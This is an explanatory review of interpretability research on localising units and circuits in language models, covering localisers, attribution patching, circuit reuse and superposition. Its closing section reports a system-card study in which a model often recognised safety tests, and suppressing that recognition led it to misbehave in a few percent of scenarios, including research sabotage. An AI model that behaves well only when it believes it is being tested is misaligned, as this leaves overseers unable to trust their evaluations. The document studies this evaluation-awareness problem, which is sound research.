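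The language units therefore matter to language, but they may matter just as much to other tasks. People with damage confined to the brain's language regions can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that models show no such dissociation, because a model that has lost its language units can't understand its input and so fails at any task given in words. Yet the same units responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code. A unit that responds weakly to equations still matters to algebra if the model needs it to read the question.

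The contrast is also less clean in a model than in a person. The researchers cut each text off after 12 tokens to keep the texts equally long. A non-word such as "detlerence" usually breaks into several tokens, so the model probably received only a few non-words, and the last token was often a fragment. Some of the selected units may therefore respond to whole words rather than to anything about sentences. The ablations show that the units matter either way, but not that they matter for the reason the contrast suggests.

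### Localisers for reasoning and for other minds

AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed two other localisers from brain research. One targets the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become more active as many kinds of task get harder. It compares hard sums with easy ones. The other targets theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. It compares stories about a person with a false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. Both kinds of story describe something that misrepresents the world, but only the first requires thinking about a mind.

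They ablated the top 1% of units for each localiser in ten models, this time all trained to follow instructions. They tested reasoning with four-option mathematics questions, and theory of mind with ToMi, a collection of short stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while another character is away. The average effects across the ten models are much weaker than those for language.

| | Intact | Selected units ablated | Random units ablated |
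|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 37.5% | 34.3% | 35.7% |
| Stories about beliefs | 64.9% | 60.0% | 60.1% |

On average, the units selected for theory of mind were no more important to these stories than random units. In some models, however, the localiser seemed to work. Phi-3.5-Mini's mathematics score fell from 40.3% to 32.1% without its selected units and improved slightly without random ones. In Mistral-7B, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered the score on the stories by 9.5 points, and removing random units lowered it by 3.5. But in Qwen2.5-3B, removing the selected units lowered the score by 3.8 points, and removing random units lowered it by 17.1.

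Some of these models scored too low before ablation to show much of a drop. Falcon-7B, for example, got 24.8% of the mathematics questions right, no better than guessing. A score can also fall without the model losing an ability. Ablating Phi-3.5-Mini's theory-of-mind units lowered its accuracy on false-belief stories from 51% to 18% but raised its accuracy on true-belief stories from 86% to 98%. This looks more like a shift towards one type of answer than a failure to follow the story, and ablating random units caused almost the same shift.

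A larger study soon made the case for these two localisers look even weaker. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They used three theory-of-mind benchmarks and three mathematics benchmarks, two of which include images. They ablated the top 1% of units and random units, and also the least active 1%.

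Ablating the top units did not reliably do more harm than ablating either control set. On the text-only mathematics questions, ablating the least active units did significantly more harm than ablating the top ones. The researchers then ablated the arithmetic units and tested the models on the three theory-of-mind benchmarks. Performance fell more on all three than when they ablated the units selected for theory of mind.

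This last comparison is a useful check that the earlier study lacked. Even if disabling the theory-of-mind units had done more damage than disabling random units, they might have been units that every task needs. Comparing them with units selected for another task tests whether they are specific to theory of mind, and they failed that test.

### Why might these localisers have failed?

The theory-of-mind localiser has only ten stories of each kind. That is enough to find the corresponding regions in a person, where the researcher already knows roughly where to look. In a model, the researcher ranks every unit, sometimes more than 100,000 of them. Suppose a unit's average really does differ between the two kinds of story, by half of its usual variation from story to story. With $n$ stories of each kind, its expected score is about

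$$t \approx 0.5\sqrt{n/2}$$

The expected score for a unit with a real preference is 5.5 with 240 texts of each kind but only 1.1 with ten. If no unit distinguished the stories, the top 1% would score above about 2.6 by chance with ten stories of each kind. A unit with a real preference would therefore usually rank below hundreds of units that had none.

The arithmetic localiser used 100 sums of each kind, so a small sample can't explain its result. The contrast is more likely to be the problem. The hard sums used numbers between 100 and 200 and the easy ones used numbers up to 20, so units that respond to large numbers would rank highly whether or not they help to add them. Hard sums are useful in studies of people because they demand more effort, but a transformer performs the same number of operations on each token however hard the sum is, so there is no obvious reason for it to have units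 that respond to difficulty itself.

The two studies also scored answers differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the available options, while Jamaa and colleagues had the model write its answer. A model that still preferred the right option after ablation but wrote nonsense would score perfectly by the first method and zero by the second. Written answers are closer to how people use these models, but they make any general damage look like a loss of the ability being tested. This may have hidden some small specific effects, but it doesn't explain why the least active units sometimes mattered most.

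### More stories and closer pairs

If the number of stories is part of the problem, larger localisers should do better. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write 100 examples for each condition of four theory-of-mind localisers. The localisers cover false beliefs, what people mean by what they say, what players expect of each other in economic games, and whether someone caused harm intentionally. With 100 examples, the unit in the calculation above would have an expected score of 3.5. The researchers report causal evidence for localised theory-of-mind units, which the ten-story version did not consistently provide.

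The researchers mainly wanted to know whether models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatics (understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words). They call their evidence for shared mechanisms suggestive. Part of it is a correlation of 0.68, across 48 models, between accuracy on the two kinds of task. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its pragmatics score better than two general language benchmarks did. But models that are better at one thing tend to be better at most things. Two abilities can also improve together without sharing any units, so evidence of shared units has to come from the ablations.

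A closer contrast should also help. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) studied grammar using pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. The pairs came from BLiMP, which has 1,000 for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. In seven models, the researchers used half of the pairs for a phenomenon to find the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the grammatical version. They then ablated those units and tested the model on the other half.

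Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop again varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B to 0.8 in DeepSeek-7B. Ablating 5% of units instead lowered accuracy by 15.2 points for selected units and 12.7 for random ones. Ablating that many units damages a model so much that the choice of units matters little.

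The selected units were also very consistent. For each phenomenon, the sets selected using two halves of the data overlapped by 63% to 95%, compared with 1% expected by chance. Kryvosheieva's group found no significant relationship between this overlap and how much the ablation reduced performance on the phenomenon. We would expect such a relationship if a reliable response were a sign of importance.

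The sets of units for different kinds of agreement, such as "these hats" and "the hats are", shared 15% to 23% of their units, while sets for agreement and for other phenomena shared only 6% to 8%. This overlap is better evidence of a grammatical category than a response to one kind of sentence would be, but it was measured from activity, not ablation.

Two groups tested Mistral-7B and GPT2-XL on BLiMP after ablating 1% of their units. Ablating the units picked out by the original language localiser, which respond more strongly to sentences than to non-words, lowered Mistral's score by 21.6 points, while ablating units chosen for the phenomenon under test lowered it by 12.7. In GPT2-XL the drops were 8.5 and 4.1 points. The units found by the broad contrast were therefore more important to grammar than those found by the narrow one, presumably because they were important to nearly everything.

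### Do large activations explain the damage?

Some units may be important because their activations are large rather than because of any task. The most likely examples are the few coordinates where Mingjie Sun and colleagues found enormous, almost constant values. When they set these values to zero at a single layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the model stopped working, but when they fixed them at their averages, its performance hardly changed. Setting such a coordinate to zero will therefore cause severe damage that has nothing to do with the contrast that selected it.

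Random sets of units will sometimes include a crucial coordinate. Suppose a single coordinate is crucial in each of 28 layers. The chance that a random 1% of units includes it in at least one layer is $1 - 0.99^{28} \approx 25\%$. This might explain why random ablations were occasionally so harmful, as in Qwen2.5-3B. With only three random draws per model, one unlucky draw has a large effect on the average.

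It is less clear that the localisers favour these coordinates, because a large value that never changes gets a low score in a t-test. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also checked whether unusual units get selected whatever the contrast. They took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and ran the localiser on each half of the data. The two sets of units overlapped by 1.03%, almost exactly what would be expected by chance. If the localiser always selected a few extreme units, the overlap would have been much higher.

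This control concerns which units get selected, not why ablating them does harm. A unit could be selected because it responds to grammar, while ablating it does harm mostly because later layers rely on its usual size. The results from replacing activations with averages instead of zeros are more relevant to that question. This replacement still did more harm in the selected units than in random ones, so removing a large constant value is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But an average restores a unit's usual value only if that value is similar at every token. A coordinate that is 1,000 at the first of 12 tokens and 0.2 at the others averages 83.5, which is far from its actual value at every token.

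Averaging over tokens may also have affected the selection. For the arithmetic and theory-of-mind localisers, AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged each unit's activation over the whole text. A coordinate that is 1,000 at the first token and close to zero afterwards would average about 100 over 10 tokens and 62.5 over 16, so its average depends mainly on the text's length. In a model that reads numbers digit by digit, the hard sums are longer, so this coordinate would reliably average lower on them and end up near the bottom of a ranking by contrast.

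If Jamaa and colleagues averaged and ranked in the same way, this could explain why disabling the supposedly inactive units did the most harm in mathematics. Units at the bottom of such a ranking respond most reliably to the easy sums, so they are not idle. The explanation is speculative, but leaving the first token out of the average would be a simple test.

A better control than random units would match the selected units in typical size, variation and layer. Layer matters because the language and arithmetic units cluster in certain layers, whereas random units are spread over all of them. Removing 300 units from one layer may well do more harm than removing ten from each of 30 layers. The theory-of-mind units are spread more evenly, and removing them did about as much damage as removing random ones.

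### Selecting neurons by their effect on the answer

Another approach is to stop selecting units by activity alone. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used attribution patching, the fast estimate of activation patching. They wrote pairs of prompts with different right answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each feed-forward neuron $i$, they calculated

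$$\text{score}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

and added up the scores over all the pairs for a task. Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, and $m$ is the logit of the original prompt's answer minus the logit of the alternative's. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the prompts and the answer is sensitive to that activation.

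Suppose the prompts are "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", and two neurons behave as follows.

| | "keys" | "key" | Difference | Effect on answer per unit of activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

If two neurons vary equally from one sentence to the next, a localiser will select the one that responds more strongly to the plural, even if it has no influence on the verb. Attribution patching selects the neuron that does influence the verb.

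Han and colleagues applied this to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks tested language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. In a physical task, the model had to say whether a surface reflects or absorbs a torch's light, and the prompts swapped charcoal for a steel blade. In a social task, "Ali gives orders to Wei" became "Ali gets orders from Wei", and the model had to say which of them is the boss. The researchers kept only pairs where the model got both answers right, which avoided the problem of models guessing from the start.

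They took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured how far the sets for two tasks overlapped:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{neurons in both sets}}{\text{neurons in either set}}$$

The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Since the sets are the same size, two tasks shared roughly 23% of their neurons within a domain and 6% across domains. Two random sets would share about 0.1%. The domains are therefore far from separate, although tasks within a domain share many more neurons. The gap also depends on the cut-off. With the top 5% of neurons, the overlaps were 14.1% within a domain and 10.2% across domains.

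To test whether the neurons mattered, the researchers chose them using one task and intervened on them during another. For example, they might choose neurons using addition, then run the model on a logic problem with those neurons set to the values they would have on the alternative version of that problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

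| Domain the neurons came from | Fall on other tasks in that domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning strongly affects the average of 25.9 because it supplies 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of different tasks within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant, so theory of mind remains the weakest case even with the new method.

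### What the new method changes

Attribution patching already takes account of a neuron's effect on the answer, so it would not be surprising if the selected neurons affected the task used to select them. Han and colleagues leave out tests on that same task. They find that neurons selected on one task also affect other tasks in the same domain and have little effect on tasks outside it. This result is informative because the scores for a single task did not guarantee it.

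It also suggests that when a localiser finds no important units for reasoning, it may have missed them. The earlier results of Jamaa and colleagues are therefore evidence against the localiser, but only weak evidence that models have no specialised units.

The overlap doesn't come from the prompts alone. Tasks in the same domain have similar vocabulary, but grouping the tasks by shared neurons recovered the four domains more accurately than grouping them by the similarity of their prompts. Similarity of meaning still accounted for part of the pattern, most of all when the researchers measured it with a model designed to compare whole sentences. They also ran the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. It separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

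Similar answers are harder to rule out as an explanation. The method examines neurons at the last token, just before the model answers, and many tasks in a domain require the same sort of answer. Some neurons might help the model choose between numbers without doing any arithmetic. The overlap between sums in digits and sums in words counts against the simplest version of this explanation, since the answers are different tokens. But seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template, with two worked examples before the question.

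The size of the effects also depends on the intervention. Patching a neuron with its value from the alternative problem removes its helpful contribution and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also replaced the activations with averages and with zeros. The falls within a domain were then between 1.5 and 8.5 points, compared with between 5.6 and 32.9 under patching. They were still larger than the falls on other domains, which stayed below one point. The neurons therefore still appear specialised, but the model depends on them much less than the patching results suggest.

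Patching also tests only what differs between the two prompts. The activation of a neuron that tracks grammar would hardly change between "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", so patching could miss the neuron even if the model needs it to read the sum. Replacing activations with zeros or averages avoids this problem, and doing this to the language neurons still had little effect on other domains.

That seems to contradict the first localiser study, where models could do nothing without their language units, but the two groups removed very different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues set coordinates of the residual stream to zero, which erases everything the earlier layers added there, whereas removing a feed-forward neuron takes away only one contribution to that total. AlKhamissi's contrast between sentences and non-words picks out units that a model may need to read anything at all, while Han's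 choice between "is" and "are" picks out neurons that help with one decision at the end of a sentence. Both groups call what they found language-specific, but only Han's neurons were shown to matter mainly to language.

The better results for reasoning cannot be credited to attribution patching alone, because Han and colleagues also used mostly larger models, more closely matched prompts, a different kind of unit and a different intervention from the localiser studies. They also did not compare their neurons with neurons selected by activity. A direct test would rank the same feed-forward neurons twice on the same pairs of prompts, once by t-test and once by attribution, then ablate equal numbers from each list in the same way. If ablating the neurons with the highest t-values did as much damage specific to reasoning as ablating those with the highest attribution scores, the stimuli and controls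 in the earlier studies would be at fault. If it did less, a strong response to a task would be a poor way to find the neurons that matter to it, even with a good contrast.

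## Does a model component keep its role when the task changes?

Han and colleagues found neurons that matter to several tasks, but a component can matter to two tasks and do something different in each. For example, an attention head might copy a number in arithmetic and link a verb to its subject in grammar. A researcher who had worked out its role in grammar would then be wrong to assume it had the same role in arithmetic. A good way to look for such differences is to change the task while keeping the information in the prompt the same.

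### Two questions about the same facts

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, told models whether each of three arrows, A→B, B→C and A→C, was present in a tiny network. Under the instruction "compose path", the models had to answer whether A→B and B→C were both present. Under "read direct edge", they had to answer whether A→C was present. The researchers took measurements only on networks for which the two questions had opposite answers.

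In each of five open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, researchers selected three attention heads at increasing depths (H1, H2 and H3) and one later site in the residual stream. They measured a head's influence on a later site in three steps.

1. Using separate prompts, they found the direction in which each site's activation differs between the two instructions, after removing the direction that separates true answers from false ones. One standard deviation along this direction counts as one unit.
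2. They pushed the head's output two units along its direction, and in another run two units the opposite way.
3. They let the rest of the model respond, and measured where the later site ended up along its own direction.

If $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are the positions of site $j$ after the two pushes on head $i$, the influence is

$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^+ - z_j^-}{4}$$

They measured importance separately, as the effect on the answer. If $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one, then

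$$P_i = m - m_i^{\text{replace}}$$

where $m_i^{\text{replace}}$ is the same margin after replacing the activation at site $i$ with its average. The smallest model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, gave these results for H1:

| Influence of H1 on | Compose path | Read direct edge |
|---|---|---|
| H2 | −0.0145 | 0.0010 |
| H3 | 0.0107 | 0.0238 |
| The later residual site | 0.0446 | 0.0346 |

The facts were identical, but H1's influence on H3 more than doubled and its influence on H2 fell almost to zero. All of these effects are small, since even at 0.0238, shifting H1 by one standard deviation moves H3 by only about a fortieth of a standard deviation. In the four larger models, the biggest changes involved H2. When the question changed to the direct edge, H2's influence on H3 rose in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and its influence on the residual site fell in Qwen3-14B and Falcon-H1-7B.

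Mohapatra and Bassett also report that influence changes more than importance does. They treated the six influence values as a vector and measured how many degrees it turned between the tasks, then did the same for the four importance values. In Gemma, the influence vector turned about 30 degrees more than the importance vector. But the residual site supplies at least 97.8% of the importance vector's squared length, so that vector can hardly turn whatever the heads do. Without the residual site, the difference between the two angles was compatible with zero in all four models compared. In Gemma, the vector of the heads' influence on one another then turned by only half a degree, so its proportions stayed almost exactly the same. There is therefore little support for the claim that the heads' roles change more than their importance.

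### Changing the question inside the model

Changing the instruction also changes the words in the prompt. To separate the two effects, Mohapatra and Bassett changed the task by editing the model's activations and kept the text the same. They numbered the three facts and asked either "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" or the same question about Fact 2. They used reference prompts to calculate the average difference in activation between the two questions, before layer 12 and from the fact number in the question onwards. They then added this difference to the model's activations while the prompt still asked about Fact 1.

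Gemma and Qwen switched to the answer for the other fact on all 512 prompts where the answers differed, and kept the right answer on all 512 where the answers were the same. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

The researchers then measured how much each head's output changed when a fact went from absent to present. The table gives the mean squared change when the written question was still about Fact 1.

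| Head | Response to Fact 1, before and after the edit | Response to Fact 2, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

After the edit, the label "the head for Fact 1" would have been wrong for Gemma's H3. The pattern of influence among the selected sites also moved most of the way to the pattern for the other question. Its squared distance from that pattern fell by 93.2% in Gemma and 76.7% in Qwen.

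But these heads account for only a small part of the change in the answer. When the researchers restored H2 or H3 to its unedited output and left the edit in place elsewhere, they undid between 0.6% and 1.6% of the shift in the answer's margin. The information must also take other paths through the model, or later parts of the model must compensate for the restored head.

### Does context help to predict a head's effects?

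If a head's effect depends on the task, a researcher who knows the task should predict that effect better. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett pushed H2 in two directions and recorded the resulting differences in output, $a_1$ and $a_2$ at H2 and $b_1$ and $b_2$ at H3. They combined these into a table of numbers that converts a change at H2 into a predicted change at H3:

$$M = \frac{b_1 a_1^{\top}}{2\,|a_1|^2} + \frac{b_2 a_2^{\top}}{2\,|a_2|^2}$$

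They made one such map for the unedited model and one for the edited model. Then they replaced H2's output with its value from a prompt that differed in one fact, and predicted what would happen at H3. Using the map for the model's current state, rather than the average of the two maps, reduced the mean squared error by 53.6% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen.

The figure for Qwen is low partly because neither map predicts much. Compared with predicting no change at H3, the matching map removes 82% of the error in Gemma but only 19% in Qwen. The researchers also had to measure each map on the same prompt for which they were making predictions. So the result shows that the relation between H2 and H3 depends on the task, but it doesn't provide a rule that would work on a new prompt.

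The researchers also tested versions of Gemma and Qwen trained further on graph tasks. The task was to determine whether two arrows were both present, so one arrow could affect the answer only if the other was there. The researchers added the same change to H2 whether the other arrow was present or absent. The mean squared response at H3 was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, when the arrow could decide the answer. This is better evidence of context-dependence than the earlier comparisons because the change to H2 was identical. In Gemma, though, this difference appeared for only one of the two arrows once the researchers had subtracted the effect of random changes.

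### A new role or the same one?

In Gemma, H3 responded to Fact 1 with a strength of 16.4 before the edit and to Fact 2 with a strength of 16.7 after it. The head can be described as switching from tracking Fact 1 to tracking Fact 2, or as carrying the status of whichever fact the question was about. Under the second description, its operation stayed the same, just as looking up two names in a phone book is the same operation even though it gives two different numbers.

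Both descriptions fit the measurements, but they lead to different expectations about a new question. If the head carries the requested fact, it should respond mainly to Fact 3 when the question is about Fact 3. A list of what the head did in two contexts gives no reason to expect this. The same dispute arises over context-sensitive functions in brains, but a researcher can run the extra test on a model in minutes.

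A head can also keep its operation while its contribution changes, because later parts use its output differently. The changes in influence are evidence of this, but each influence value includes effects that pass through all the parts between the head and the model's output, so it doesn't show which later part made the difference. The evidence is also limited to three heads per model and artificial questions about three arrows. In the four larger models, the researchers selected the heads partly because interfering with them harmed the answers. The results may differ for larger models and longer texts.

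### Heads that copy both names and colours

Some attention heads seem to perform the same operation in tasks that look quite different. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model. They worked backwards from the answer to find each task's circuit, the set of connected parts that produces the answer. To do this, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change reach only chosen later parts of the model.

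In the names task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to predict "Matthew". Its circuit works roughly like this:

1. Some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this to reduce the attention that later heads pay to "Robert".
3. Mover heads attend to the remaining name and raise its probability as the next word.

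In the colours task, the model reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of the pencil. It again detects the repeated word and uses mover heads to copy the answer, but between these steps it relies on other heads to gather information about which object the question refers to. Of the 32 heads that were important to at least one task, 25 were important to both. The most important mover heads copied names in one task and colours in the other.

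The inhibition heads were also active in the colours task, but they attended to all the colours rather than only the wrong ones. Replacing their activations with those from another input slightly improved the model's preference for the right answer, although it should have weakened that preference if the heads were helping. A researcher who knew these heads from the names task might have seen them active in the colours task and mistakenly inferred that they were suppressing wrong answers.

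The model got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. Merullo and colleagues then forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours: the three inhibition heads and one that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit. So the inhibition heads could perform their usual operation in the new task but had been receiving poor input, which Barack would call competence without performance.

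*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also finds stable operations, mostly for copying. It compares circuits found using inputs from different frequency bands. It reports that the parts shared across bands include unusually many heads that attend to the previous token. In the three largest models, the shared parts also include unusually many induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The circuits look different for different inputs, but the copying mechanism is largely the same.

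*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines attention heads that make a model more likely to repeat words from its prompt. Searches based on different relations between words repeatedly find a shared component that has the same effect across families of relations. The sets of heads they return otherwise differ, which makes the heads look specific to those relations. Changing the family of relations mostly adjusts how the shared component works rather than replacing it.

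Rewording a prompt may change an attention head's role less than changing the task does. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), on average 73% of the heads identified for a task were the same under two styles of prompt, and these shared heads produced the same outputs. Heads shared between different tasks often produced different outputs for each task.

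### What shared parts do not establish

A part may belong to the circuits for two tasks because the model uses the same method for both, or because it needs that part for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tried to tell these apart using six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models. They estimated each part's effect with a refinement of attribution patching. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effects. They defined the task's circuit as the parts kept in at least half of the examples. They did this once for whole attention heads and feed-forward networks, and once for single neurons.

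| | Heads and feed-forward networks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's parts that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

When the circuits were made of whole attention heads and feed-forward networks, the same parts kept appearing, but ablating the addition circuit typically harmed logic about as much as ablating the logic circuit did. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their tasks, but few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next. In Llama-3.2-3B, the 17 parts shared by all six circuits were 14 feed-forward networks and three attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the first token, as idle heads do.

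These results also depend heavily on the method. Two methods of estimating a part's effect produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by an average of 23%, while one of these methods produced circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 56%. A researcher who compared circuits for different tasks from different papers could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference in role.

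Li and Subramani think studies like Merullo's cannot distinguish a shared method from a part that every task needs. This is a fair criticism of the 78% figure, but Merullo and colleagues also showed that changing the inhibition heads affected the mover heads in the specific ways their account predicts. Changing a part that every task needs would not obviously have those effects. Merullo and colleagues also compared only attention heads, while much of the overlap that Li and Subramani found came from feed-forward networks.

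Two tasks can also share components because their answers are similar. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that some of the attention heads selected for a symbolic task also have effects in a version written in ordinary language. Both versions ask for "yes" or "no", so the comparison cannot show whether the model weighs evidence the same way in both or only produces the answer the same way.

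Different components can also play the same role. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) compares how models track the contents of a box when a text describes them and when it says that someone put an object there. One group of attention heads had almost no members in common between the two cases. Yet patching this group from one case into the other worked better than patching any other group, which suggests that it links objects to boxes in both cases. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly finds that, across six instruction-following tasks, attention heads mostly gather and route information, while neurons store it early on and act on it later. But the heads and neurons that matter most differ from task to task.

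Klein suggested treating the network of active regions as the context for a region's function. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for such networks in models by finding groups of neurons whose outputs rise and fall together. Groups found in one set of texts matched groups found in individual new texts 2,716 times in GPT-2, but only 19 times in ChatGLM3-6B, the largest model tested. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide functions more finely, so short texts and ten groups were not enough to find the networks. That may be true, but the results still provide little evidence for recurring networks in larger models.

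### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

Even when a model has a stable representation of something, no single unit may correspond to it. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which they called superposition. Suppose a model has to record three things, French, computer code and dates, using only two units. It could use these values:

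| What the text contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | −1 | 0 |
| Code | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Dates | 0.5 | −0.87 |

A later neuron can detect code by calculating $0.5u_1 + 0.87u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two values. The result is about 1 for code and −0.5 for French or dates. If the neuron outputs zero for negative numbers, as many do, it responds only to code. This works less well when features occur together. A text with code and dates gives values of 1 and 0, so the result is only 0.5. But most features are absent from most texts, so a model can represent many more of them with only occasional interference.

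Unit 1 has the same value for code and dates, which are unrelated. A localiser that compared code with French would select it, and a researcher might call it a code unit. Its activity on the dates in a history article would then look like evidence that the model was processing code. For the same reason, two tasks that use different features may share a unit, a head or a whole feed-forward network.

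Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover a model's separate features. When Li and Subramani repeated their analysis with these features in Gemma-2-2B, the circuits were about as specific as those made of neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples. Training an autoencoder again may also produce different features, but Hu and colleagues note that the larger sets of directions spanned by the features stay much the same. Claims about groups of features may therefore be more reliable than claims about single features.

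### Labels that depend on the dataset

Researchers usually name a neuron or feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. For unit 1 above, these texts would all contain code if they came from a programming forum and dates if they came from a history encyclopaedia, so either set would suggest a clear but misleading label.

In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT often had an obvious theme within one dataset but could have a different theme in another. They called this an interpretability illusion. Each dataset covers only part of what the neuron responds to, and the sentences that activate it most are a small and unusual sample of that part.

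Language models now write many of these labels, so millions of features can be labelled, but the problem remains. In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested labels GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron was active on texts that fitted its label and inactive on others, and whether changing the neuron had the effects its label implied. Even the labels with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or none of the expected effect.

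Features from sparse autoencoders can also have exceptions that don't show up in the examples that activate them most strongly. David Chanin and colleagues reported in 2025 that a feature may appear to detect words beginning with a certain letter but fail to activate on some of them, because a feature for the particular word activates instead. A feature's failure to activate is therefore poor evidence that the thing it is named after is absent.

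### Reading awareness of a test from active features

AI companies now use feature activations to investigate what their models are doing. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, gives a detailed example. During safety tests, the model often wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model also represented this internally, and whether that representation made it behave better.

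The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer. They ran an early version of the model and the final version on the same test scenarios, and looked for the features whose average activation had risen most. Several concerned fake or fictional content. They had labelled the features, mostly automatically and sometimes by hand, based on example texts and the output words each feature promotes. The feature they called "fake or suspicious content", for example, is active on false statements and made-up terms, and promotes words such as "fraud".

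Inferring from these features that the model treats the scenario as a test is a reverse inference, and there are obvious alternative explanations. Many of the scenarios involve fraud, blackmail or tampering with files, so they contain something suspicious whether or not the story is real. Comparing two versions of the model on the same text controls for the text, but the final version may just have become more sensitive to suspicious behaviour. The feature labels are not conclusive either. In tests about financial crime, the feature that rose most was labelled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay" by staff, but perhaps it responds to role play in general and the label is too narrow.

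Anthropic therefore supported its interpretation with interventions. The researchers selected ten features and made four other directions by subtracting activations on pairs of sentences, such as one calling a scenario real from one calling it fictional. They then inhibited these directions by pushing the model's activations the opposite way at every token. Without this intervention, on 100 scenarios designed to tempt the model into wrongdoing, it mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made it mention being tested less often. Inhibiting some of them also made it misbehave, in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios. Inhibiting ten random features reduced the mentions by less and caused no misbehaviour.

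The effect on behaviour varied between tests. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in those about financial crime. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might combine a representation of tests with one of good behaviour, though it considers this less likely because the labels and sentence pairs do not refer to ethics. In one example, the researchers also could not tell whether inhibiting a direction had removed the model's recognition of a test or impaired its reasoning. They had set the strength of the intervention to produce the largest effects that left the text coherent, which adds to the doubt.

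An intervention can show that a direction affects behaviour, but not how much it does so normally. To study that, the researchers took ten responses to each scenario from an earlier version of the model, because the final version almost always mentioned a test. Among responses that did not mention one, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. They did even worse when the researchers measured them on the prompt alone, where they could not reflect what the model had just written. So the features seem to have a small effect on the model's behaviour, and their activation in one transcript is weak evidence of what the model will do.

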